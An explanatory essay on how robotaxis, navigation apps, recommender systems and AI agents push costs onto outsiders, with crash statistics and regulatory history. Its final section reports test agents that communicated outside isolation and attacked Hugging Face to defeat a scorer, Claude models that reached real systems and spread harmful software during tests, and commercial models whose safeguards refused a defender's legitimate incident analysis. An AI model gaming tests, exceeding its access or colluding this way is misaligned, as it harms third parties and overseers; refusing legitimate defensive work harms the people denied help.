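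The remote-assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this information. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition, so the crash may have been only one reason the service ended.

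Judged by its cause, the dragging was mainly a failure of perception, not of the rule about pulling over. A car with the same rule that had detected the woman underneath it would presumably have stayed put, since any sensible collision penalty would outweigh the benefit of clearing the lane.

But the rule was also flawed, because it let a car that had just hit someone drive off again before anyone had checked where she was. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. If the contractors saw what was happening straight away, the wait might have been short. Either better perception or a more cautious rule could have prevented the dragging, so the blame can't sensibly be divided into percentages.

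Two years later, cars waiting for a human to confirm their next move jammed San Francisco. The two cases don't conflict, because waiting does more harm in some situations than in others. Robotaxis seldom run people over, so a company could require a human check after every such crash and block very few streets, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars wait at the same time. A general preference for stopping, or for clearing the lane, would lead to the wrong action in one of these cases.

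### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, describe many of these cars as "narrowly safe", meaning that they avoid crashing into things but have harmful side effects for other road users. Koopman and Widen think part of the problem is how the industry defines safety.

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. It covers only physical injury to people caused by a malfunction, meaning a failure or behaviour that the designers did not intend. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance because its designers programmed it to stop when in doubt has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448 adds hazards from incomplete requirements or technical limits, but Koopman and Widen say it still assumes that most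 losses will come from crashes.

They propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, which anyone with a stake in the outcome can contribute. A low crash risk would be one of several constraints. They also extend the definition of a loss to include "negative societal externalities", so a blocked ambulance counts even if the patient recovers.

A target for total road deaths is not enough, because it can be met while more pedestrians die. In one example, automation halves the number of people killed on the roads but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people used to die each year, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would now die, including 40 pedestrians. Many people would object to making passengers safer by putting pedestrians in more danger. A separate limit on pedestrian deaths would rule this out.

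The proposal can also change how a car selects its path. A constrained planner still looks for the path τ with the lowest total penalty, but only among paths for which

g(τ) ≤ c

Here g(τ) might be the number of seconds the car blocks an ambulance, and c the maximum the rules allow. In the earlier example of a car choosing between a traffic lane and the kerb, the car would pull over only if the designers gave delay at least 45 per cent of its full value. With a constraint against blocking the ambulance, it would pull over whatever weight they chose.

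Koopman and Widen suggest a rule that a car should leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. Following this rule literally can be dangerous, because the car would have to move even if somebody were lying beside it. Designers would need to add a second constraint against moving after hitting a person, and then decide which takes priority when the fire engine is coming to help that person.

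Constraints do not solve the problem of omission, because developers cannot write one for a harm they have not foreseen. Koopman and Widen accept that such gaps will always exist. They want developers to keep looking for them throughout a vehicle's life, because a full analysis of how a car affects everything around it is usually beyond a development team's resources. They argue that constraints are more practical than such an analysis. For example, developers can easily tell cars to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck.

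Koopman and Widen argue that companies can't be relied on to read the existing definitions more generously, because a company whose main aim is to comply has a strong incentive to choose the reading that costs it least.

### Rules on response times and closed areas

California regulators have already imposed some constraints of this kind. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also geofence an area, or declare it closed, and companies must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where and when it operates. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations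 establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

These rules address real failures. During the blackout, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told companies to avoid the area around a fire. But answering calls is not enough if nobody moves the car. When the ambulance was delayed, staff had already reported the problem and were waiting for someone to come and fix it. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, an article for the association of California cities, explains that existing state law did not require companies to send help to the scene. SB 1246, a state bill awaiting an Assembly vote in August 2026, would set standards for the technicians who do this work and for remote operators.

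Three days after the emergency rules took effect, San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations caused a huge traffic jam, and Waymo cars stuck in it ran out of battery and stopped in the road. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reported that Waymo employees, the fire department and others took several hours to clear them. The episode is weak evidence about the rules in general, since they were so new, but they don't address this kind of failure, because a car with a flat battery can't follow an order to leave the area.

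Later that month, Kevin Mullin, a congressman from California, introduced a federal bill, the *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds, and companies would have two minutes to comply when officials ask them to keep their cars out of an area. Such a request could last up to 72 hours, with extensions. The Secretary of Transportation would have two years to write minimum standards for how emergency crews can communicate with, move and disable the cars. Companies that broke the rules could face civil penalties.

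The bill also defines an "unplanned stoppage event" partly by its effect on other people. The term covers a car that stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without help, and one that interferes with public transport, emergency crews or roadworks. A stop could therefore count even if the car worked exactly as designed, which is close to what Koopman and Widen want.

Waymo's head of federal policy, Tiffany Moore, told KQED in *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) that the company supported a federal framework and efforts to standardise how developers work with first responders. The bill included no money for the extra training emergency services would need, a problem Mullin acknowledged. The bill had not advanced beyond its introduction by late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*.

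There is little evidence that any of this works. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo on a freeway near San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic so officers could clear debris. Officers had to block it with their own vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Five days later, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing this incident and others in construction zones. The DMV would consider lifting the ban once Waymo showed, among other things, that its cars could respond properly to emergency vehicles. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume service, and it also restricted freeway trips in its other markets.

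The ban shows that California is willing to penalise a company for endangering others, since Waymo loses the freeway trips. It provides little evidence about blocked ambulances, because the cars in these incidents had failed to stop or keep back. Testing whether the new rules reduce blockages would require comparing how often cars block the road per mile, and for how long, before and after July 2026. Companies must now report immobilised vehicles and miles travelled to the DMV, but Waymo has claimed confidentiality for the detailed records of its stoppages in the blackout. San Francisco wants to use those records to plan for the next emergency and has asked the state to reject such claims.

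## Does a low crash rate show that robotaxis are safe for everyone else?

Waymo's cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers do, and the company has relied on this record in earlier disputes, as Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But most of the crashes in the record are between vehicles, and it leaves out dangerous driving that didn't cause a crash.

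### The crash record

Waymo's own researchers led the main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. For each of eleven crash types, it compares Waymo's crash rate per mile with a human benchmark built from police reports and state mileage figures. People leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas Waymo had to report almost any contact, so the benchmark includes an estimate of the missing human crashes.

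Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent than in the benchmark, those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists 82 per cent, and those that caused serious injury or death 85 per cent. The largest difference was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96 per cent less frequent.

Waymo has since published similar figures for a much longer distance. According to EVwire (2026), the company claims 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury, over 220 million miles to March 2026. Los Angeles Times reporters analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company put more cars on the road.

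The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes that developers of self-driving cars had filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent of the crashes.

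In 64 of those crashes, a Waymo was driving without a human driver. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles this way, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but a few wrong decisions would not change the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes over that distance. For Waymo's true rate to be that high, the readers would have had to overlook 139 crashes.

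Other choices about how to make the comparison matter more in particular cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, where the human figures also cover Oakland and other places that Waymo did not then serve. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes.

The check is also not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the accounts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how such accounts can mislead. Jang used a language model to classify, from the accounts, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the companies' separate records of where the vehicles touched showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. The model's classification matched in only 7 of them. People may make fewer such errors than the model did,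 but Teoh and colleagues also relied on the written accounts to decide which vehicle struck the other.

Jang therefore used the contact records to study rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag. Self-driving cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Human drivers hit the vehicle in front and were hit from behind equally often. This supports the claim that self-driving cars seldom cause rear-end crashes.

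A self-driving car may still have contributed to a crash in which another vehicle hit it. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the self-driving car was stationary on impact in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Some of those cars may have braked sensibly to avoid a collision, but others may have stopped where other drivers had trouble getting past.

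### What the record shows about people outside the car

The table compares the number of crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted with the number expected if Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate. A ratio below 1 means Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than expected.

| | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Ratio (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
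| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

The results are clear for all crashes and for injuries, but not for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, where the intervals run from a large reduction to a large increase. Even together, these three groups had only 5 crashes, compared with about 9 expected. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous to them as human drivers are, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing 5 or fewer crashes.

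The IIHS data neither confirm nor contradict the reductions that Kusano and colleagues report for pedestrians and cyclists. For now, the evidence that robotaxis are safer for these groups comes mainly from Waymo. It is fairly strong, given the size of the reductions.

The absence of deaths is even weaker evidence of safety. Human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so it is unsurprising that robotaxis had none.

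Empty cars also make the injury figures harder to interpret. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and a crash involving fewer people is less likely to injure someone. In Jang's sample, 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had people aboard, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human-driven crashes.

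Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people in harm's way is a real benefit. But when nobody is hurt because the back seat was empty, a cyclist can't judge from the lack of injuries how well the car drives.

Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people do isn't enough to make a fleet safe. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

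They also left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the study. Waymo likewise compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets. The company began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, and a year later the state banned its driverless cars from them.

### Breaking the rules without a crash

A dangerous manoeuvre usually ends without harm. Suppose robotaxis illegally pass a stopped school bus 25 times, and each pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of hitting a child. The chance that all 25 passes end safely is about 97.5 per cent, so the crash count would almost certainly be zero, even though parents would have good reason to object.

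Tesla provided an early example, though a human driver was supposed to supervise its cars. In 2022 the company recalled almost 54,000 cars whose driver-assistance software could let them roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. They did this only on roads with low speed limits and when the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, which it turned off with a software update.

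Waymo's school-bus violations were more serious. The school district in Austin documented 19, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 and said it had finished updating their software in November.

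In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it. This does not prove that the cars got worse, since the period after the update was longer and schools that knew about the problem may have looked harder for it. Even so, a successful update should have left few violations. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although this period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

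The freeway incidents followed a similar pattern. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled all 3,871 of its cars. Its recall report described more than a dozen such incidents. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that he had expected to die.

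The cars returned to freeways in July with new software. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The DMV cited this incident and an attempt the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles when it imposed the freeway ban. It said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 did not "involve any injuries or collisions" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

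From what has been reported, that reply is accurate, but it doesn't address the DMV's concern. Road workers stand a few feet from fast traffic and depend on drivers to stay out of the closed lane. The danger to them would appear in crash statistics only after a car had hit one of them.

Eight days after the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, which The Straits Times describes in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The first covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo had not finished the remedy when it announced the recall on 20 November. The second covers junctions where a police officer is directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

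Outside experts generally welcomed the ban. Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He also thought it would cost Waymo a good deal, because airport trips are very valuable and are slow without freeways. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said self-driving cars remain safer than human drivers overall but often cannot understand context.

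### Which violations came from the objective?

Only the Tesla case is clear from public documents. The company's engineers set how fast a car could roll through a stop sign, and under what conditions. A Tesla with perfect perception would have rolled through the same signs, so the fault was in what the engineers had asked for. They may have thought the behaviour harmless on an empty street, since many human drivers do the same.

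Waymo's June filing on the closed lanes doesn't settle whether the fault was in the cars' objective or their perception. According to the filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the cars could enter a construction zone by wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A car that saw the closure but drove in to get away from a truck would have a faulty objective, while one that mistook the cones for harmless clutter would have faulty perception. The "and/or" allows for both, perhaps in different incidents.

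The school-bus cases are also hard to classify. NHTSA describes cars that passed a bus after slowing or stopping, so the software had probably detected something that called for caution. It may then have stopped detecting the flashing lights, or followed a rule that let it proceed once the way looked clear. NHTSA is still trying to find the causes, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

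On the freeway where officers were holding back traffic, the car tried to get around the patrol vehicles, at one point with its turn signal on. It had presumably detected them as vehicles, but it seems not to have recognized that when patrol cars drive slowly across several lanes, everyone is meant to stay behind them. If so, this was a gap in knowledge, like that of the cars that stopped for seagulls in Boston, but nobody outside Waymo can confirm it.

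The collision at the police-controlled junction seems more like a perception failure, because the trouble began when the car could no longer see the officer. But a rule to wait until the officer was back in view might also have prevented it.

### When total harm falls but one group's harm rises

A low overall crash rate can hide a shift of risk from one group to another, as in Koopman and Widen's example of pedestrian deaths that double while total deaths halve. Suppose pedestrians suffer a share *p* of all harm before automation. If automation multiplies their harm by *k* and everyone else's by *m*, then total harm changes by a factor of

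pk + (1 − p)m

In the example, 20 of the 100 deaths are pedestrians, so p is 0.2. With k at 2 and m at 0.125, the total is 0.5. The smaller a group's share of deaths, the less a given percentage change in its deaths affects the total.

In the human crash data that Teoh and colleagues used, pedestrians were involved in only about 2 per cent of crashes. If Waymo's cars had hit pedestrians at ten times the human rate, they would have had about 42 such crashes instead of 1, and 105 crashes in total instead of 64. Their overall crash rate would still have been 48 per cent lower than that of human drivers. This did not happen, but we could not have known that from the overall rate alone. We need separate figures for pedestrians, and those that Waymo has published suggest a large reduction in pedestrian crashes.

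One reason to keep checking is that people may want cars that put passengers first. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys of nearly 2,000 people in the United States about cars that must sometimes choose whom to protect. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to ride in cars that would protect them and their families at all costs. Asked how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, on a scale from 0 to 100, people gave a median answer of 59 if the government did not regulate whom the cars protect, and 21 if it required cars to minimise the total number of deaths.

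Companies that design their cars to please buyers could shift risk to people outside the car. Requiring every car to minimise total deaths would solve that problem, but it might also put people off buying self-driving cars. If those cars are much safer overall, the rule could then lead to additional deaths.

The surveys are a limited guide to robotaxis. They asked about hypothetical emergencies, and people do not always buy what they say they will. Passengers also don't choose a robotaxi's software, and a company that may have to compensate an injured pedestrian has a reason to protect pedestrians as well as passengers.

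Real choices are also less dramatic than sacrificing one person to save ten. A self-driving car passing between a lorry and a cyclist can move a few inches closer to one or the other. No single pass is likely to hurt anyone, but across millions of passes the size of the gap determines how much risk cyclists bear. To find out which road users are put at more risk, an outsider would need the formula that sets the gap or records of a great many passes.

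### Empty cars and traffic

Robotaxis can also harm people by slowing them down, even without endangering them. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) models an extreme version of this, assuming that people own self-driving cars and no longer need to park near their destination. Once the owner gets out, the car can pay for a space, look for free parking further away, go home, or keep driving around until the owner needs it again.

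Cruising is often cheaper than paying to park. Millard-Ball put its cost at about 50 cents an hour, far below what a car park in the centre of a large city charges. The hourly cost falls as traffic slows, because most of the expense of running a car depends on distance. If driving costs 25 cents a mile (an illustrative figure), an hour at 20 mph costs $5 and an hour at 2 mph costs 50 cents. The operator of a cruising car therefore saves money when traffic is slow and has no financial reason to avoid causing congestion.

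Millard-Ball used a traffic simulation of central San Francisco to estimate that 2,000 such cars could slow traffic to less than 2 mph. He also estimated that self-driving cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres. Cheap parking would encourage people to make more trips by car, and the empty driving would make each trip longer.

In this model, the cars detect traffic accurately but cause harm because their objective is to minimize their owners' costs. Millard-Ball recommends Pigou's remedy, a charge for using crowded roads.

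Robotaxi companies have different incentives from private car owners. They earn money only when a passenger is aboard, so they want to keep empty driving short. But their cars still have to drive empty to the next customer, to a charger or to a place to wait. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 per cent of the crashed Waymos were empty, and Jang found that 52 per cent of crashed driverless cars were empty. Neither figure measures the share of miles driven empty, because an empty car may crash more or less often per mile than one with a passenger.

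Empty miles affect the safety comparison as well as traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, each passenger-carrying mile would take two miles of driving, so 1.28 crashes per million miles driven would become 2.56 per million passenger-carrying miles. That is 37 per cent below the human rate of 4.06, instead of 68 per cent. In San Francisco, where Waymo's crash rate was 1.56 per million miles and the human rate was 2.40, the same assumption would give 3.12, which is 30 per cent above the human rate.

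This calculation treats every human-driven mile as useful. That makes it biased against robotaxis when they replace conventional taxis, because taxi drivers also travel empty between fares. If both drive empty equally often, the original 68 per cent still applies. The calculation is fairer when a robotaxi replaces a private car. When the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, all of the robotaxi's miles are extra traffic.

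Waymo doesn't break down its published mileage by whether anyone was aboard, and Teoh and colleagues say there are no such figures for human drivers either. They note that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or even reverse the benefit of having fewer people exposed to injury. They want companies to report their mileage by month and location, but that alone would not show how many miles were driven with no one aboard.

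## Do other automated systems push costs on to outsiders?

A robotaxi that drives empty between fares slows other people's journeys, and a human driver who follows a navigation app can do the same. The app looks for the fastest route for its user without accounting for the effect on people who live along that route or already drive on it. Recommender systems, which select the posts and videos people see online, attract similar complaints from critics who say they increase hostility between political groups. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into the systems of several organisations during tests of the agents' abilities.

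### Navigation apps

In a standard example that goes back to Pigou, everyone in a town drives to the same place by one of two roads. The main road always takes 1 hour. The back road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes 6 minutes if a tenth of them do and an hour if all of them do.

An app that minimises each user's travel time will recommend the back road to everyone, because it is never slower than the main road and is faster as long as anyone stays on the main road. If everyone follows that advice, they all spend an hour travelling. If half the drivers took each road, those on the back road would spend half an hour and the rest would still spend an hour. The average would fall to 45 minutes, and nobody would be worse off.

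More generally, the average journey in hours is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²

which is lowest when x is one half. A driver who joins the back road spends x hours on it. The extra car also slows everyone already there by a tiny amount, and those delays add up to another x hours, which the app ignores. Pigou's remedy would be a toll on the back road. If drivers regarded the toll as equivalent to half an hour of their time, they would use the back road only until x + 0.5 reached 1, so half would take each road.

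An app could also split the traffic itself, but it would have to send half its users down a road that takes twice as long as the other. Any of those users who checked a rival app would switch.

Better information can even make journeys slower. Suppose only half the drivers know about the back road, so the average journey takes 0.75 hours. An app then tells the other half, and the back road fills up until it takes an hour. The newcomers' journeys are no faster than before, and the drivers who already knew the road now take half an hour longer.

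The example so far leaves out the people who live on the back road. Suppose the noise, fumes and danger from each car harm them as much as a 0.2-hour delay would harm a driver (an invented figure). The best share of traffic on the back road then falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Even an app that coordinated its drivers perfectly would send too many cars down the back road unless its objective included the harm to residents.

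*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes the effects on residents of such streets. Besides causing jams, noise and pollution, the extra traffic can endanger children outside schools, hinder access to hospitals and wear out roads that local people pay to repair. The problem arises partly from how the apps work. They collect traffic data from their users' phones, so an app needs many users to give good advice, and many people then follow the same advice.

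The paper cites press coverage as evidence, including a 2017 New York Times article about navigation apps and quiet neighbourhoods. Press reports can show that residents noticed more cars, but not how many an app had sent, since drivers also look for shortcuts on their own when a main road jams. Kulynych and colleagues modelled when the app Waze would route drivers through Leonia, a town in New Jersey. Their model is useful for finding remedies, but it doesn't measure actual traffic in Leonia.

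Simulations can isolate the effect of the apps, but they rely on simulated drivers. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) varied the share of drivers who followed navigation services in Florence, Milan and Rome. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the reductions shrank, disappeared or became increases as more drivers did. This fits the two-road example, in which the back road is a good recommendation until too many drivers take it. The study doesn't show how much residents suffered, because a city's total emissions can fall while one street gets busier.

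The light-traffic result is also the best reply to critics of navigation apps. The apps can save time and fuel, and a city that banned them would lose those savings along with the harm. Kulynych and colleagues suggest a narrower response, protective optimization technologies, which let the people affected by a system counteract it without the provider's cooperation. For example, a town might lower its speed limits until the fastest route no longer ran through it. The cars would then go elsewhere, perhaps through the next town, and they accept that some of these tools only shift the harm.

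### Recommender systems

Twitter's objective is better documented than those of most systems. In April 2023, its ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying to it, retweeting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. People may linger on posts that make them angry, so such an algorithm could fill their feeds with hostility. But some people choose to follow angry accounts, and the algorithm may only be showing them what they chose to see.

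Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated both sets, about twenty tweets in all, in random order.

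Only the order of the tweets was random. Nobody was assigned to use one feed or the other, so the study shows how the two selections differed and how people reacted to each tweet, but not how months of reading either feed would affect them.

The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. "Out-group" means people on the other political side.

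| Rating | Algorithm's selection compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards an out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
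| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. They tested 26 outcomes, and every significant result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Participants might have misjudged the tweet authors' emotions, but a language model that answered the same questions gave broadly similar results.

The last two rows suggest that the algorithm doesn't only give people what they want. Users slightly preferred its selection overall, but they valued its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so engagement was a poor measure of what users said they wanted, at least for politics.

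Milli and colleagues instead re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, and fewer of them were hostile. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, so the new ranking protected readers but did little for the people whom the tweets attacked.

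They also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. So counting the effects on outsiders only when the user was indifferent did much better than not counting them at all. The test is limited because it used a pool of only twenty tweets, half of which the platform's engagement algorithm had already picked, and a real platform chooses from far more.

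Whether any of this makes people more polarised is much less certain. Milli and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment in which Guess and others found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking on how people felt about the other party between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Research on YouTube has also found that many viewers reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which weakens the popular claim that its recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos.

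These results are compatible. A tweet may briefly lower someone's opinion of the other party without changing it a month later. Such experiments would also miss an effect on authors. If ranking rewards hostile posts, people may write more of them, and everyone would then see more hostility, including participants whose feeds were in date order. The Facebook and Instagram findings are therefore good evidence against a large, lasting effect on individual users within a few months, but weak evidence about effects on society.

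The Twitter figures also call for some caution. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and more of them were Democrats (56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in a national survey). The study also describes how Twitter ranked posts in early 2023, before it became X.

### AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and that it ran these with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

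Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. The agents rarely gave up, and some began looking for ways to pass without solving the task.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that came up in their discussions were among the 198 that looked impossible.

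The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check their method and fail any agent that had cheated. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by stealing answers.

OpenAI gives a different account, naming attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were after the test's reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR had better evidence of motive than Hugging Face because it had about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, but it relied heavily on AI tools to read them and calls those tools "often-unreliable". The disagreement matters little for the classification, because all the accounts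 describe agents trying to pass a test by defeating its purpose, which is reward hacking, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect.

The scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI acknowledges that the flags the agents already had would have been enough, so the attack did not improve their scores. The agents attacked because they mistakenly expected a gain.

Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences of the mistake. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and to credentials for its services. Staff worked round the clock, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials. The company also brought in outside specialists and advised users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution. It found no tampering with public models. IBTimes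 UK reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with tests of this kind. OpenAI says the agents also gained control of part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models.

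When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use a model it could run on its own machines. Refusing such requests may well prevent more harm than it causes, but here a policy designed to stop other people's misuse added to the burden on Hugging Face.

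OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company with no connection to the test.

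Six runs in 141,006 is a failure rate of about 1 in 23,500. That would be reassuring for many products, but it is less reassuring when a single developer runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

Both companies argue that the test conditions explain much of the harm. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had reason to think that their targets were part of the exercise. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during such tests by a factor of more than 100. This argument addresses worries about using the products, but it does less for Hugging Face, which suffered the same damage from a test as it would have from a product.

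### Who the outsiders are, and what the designers knew

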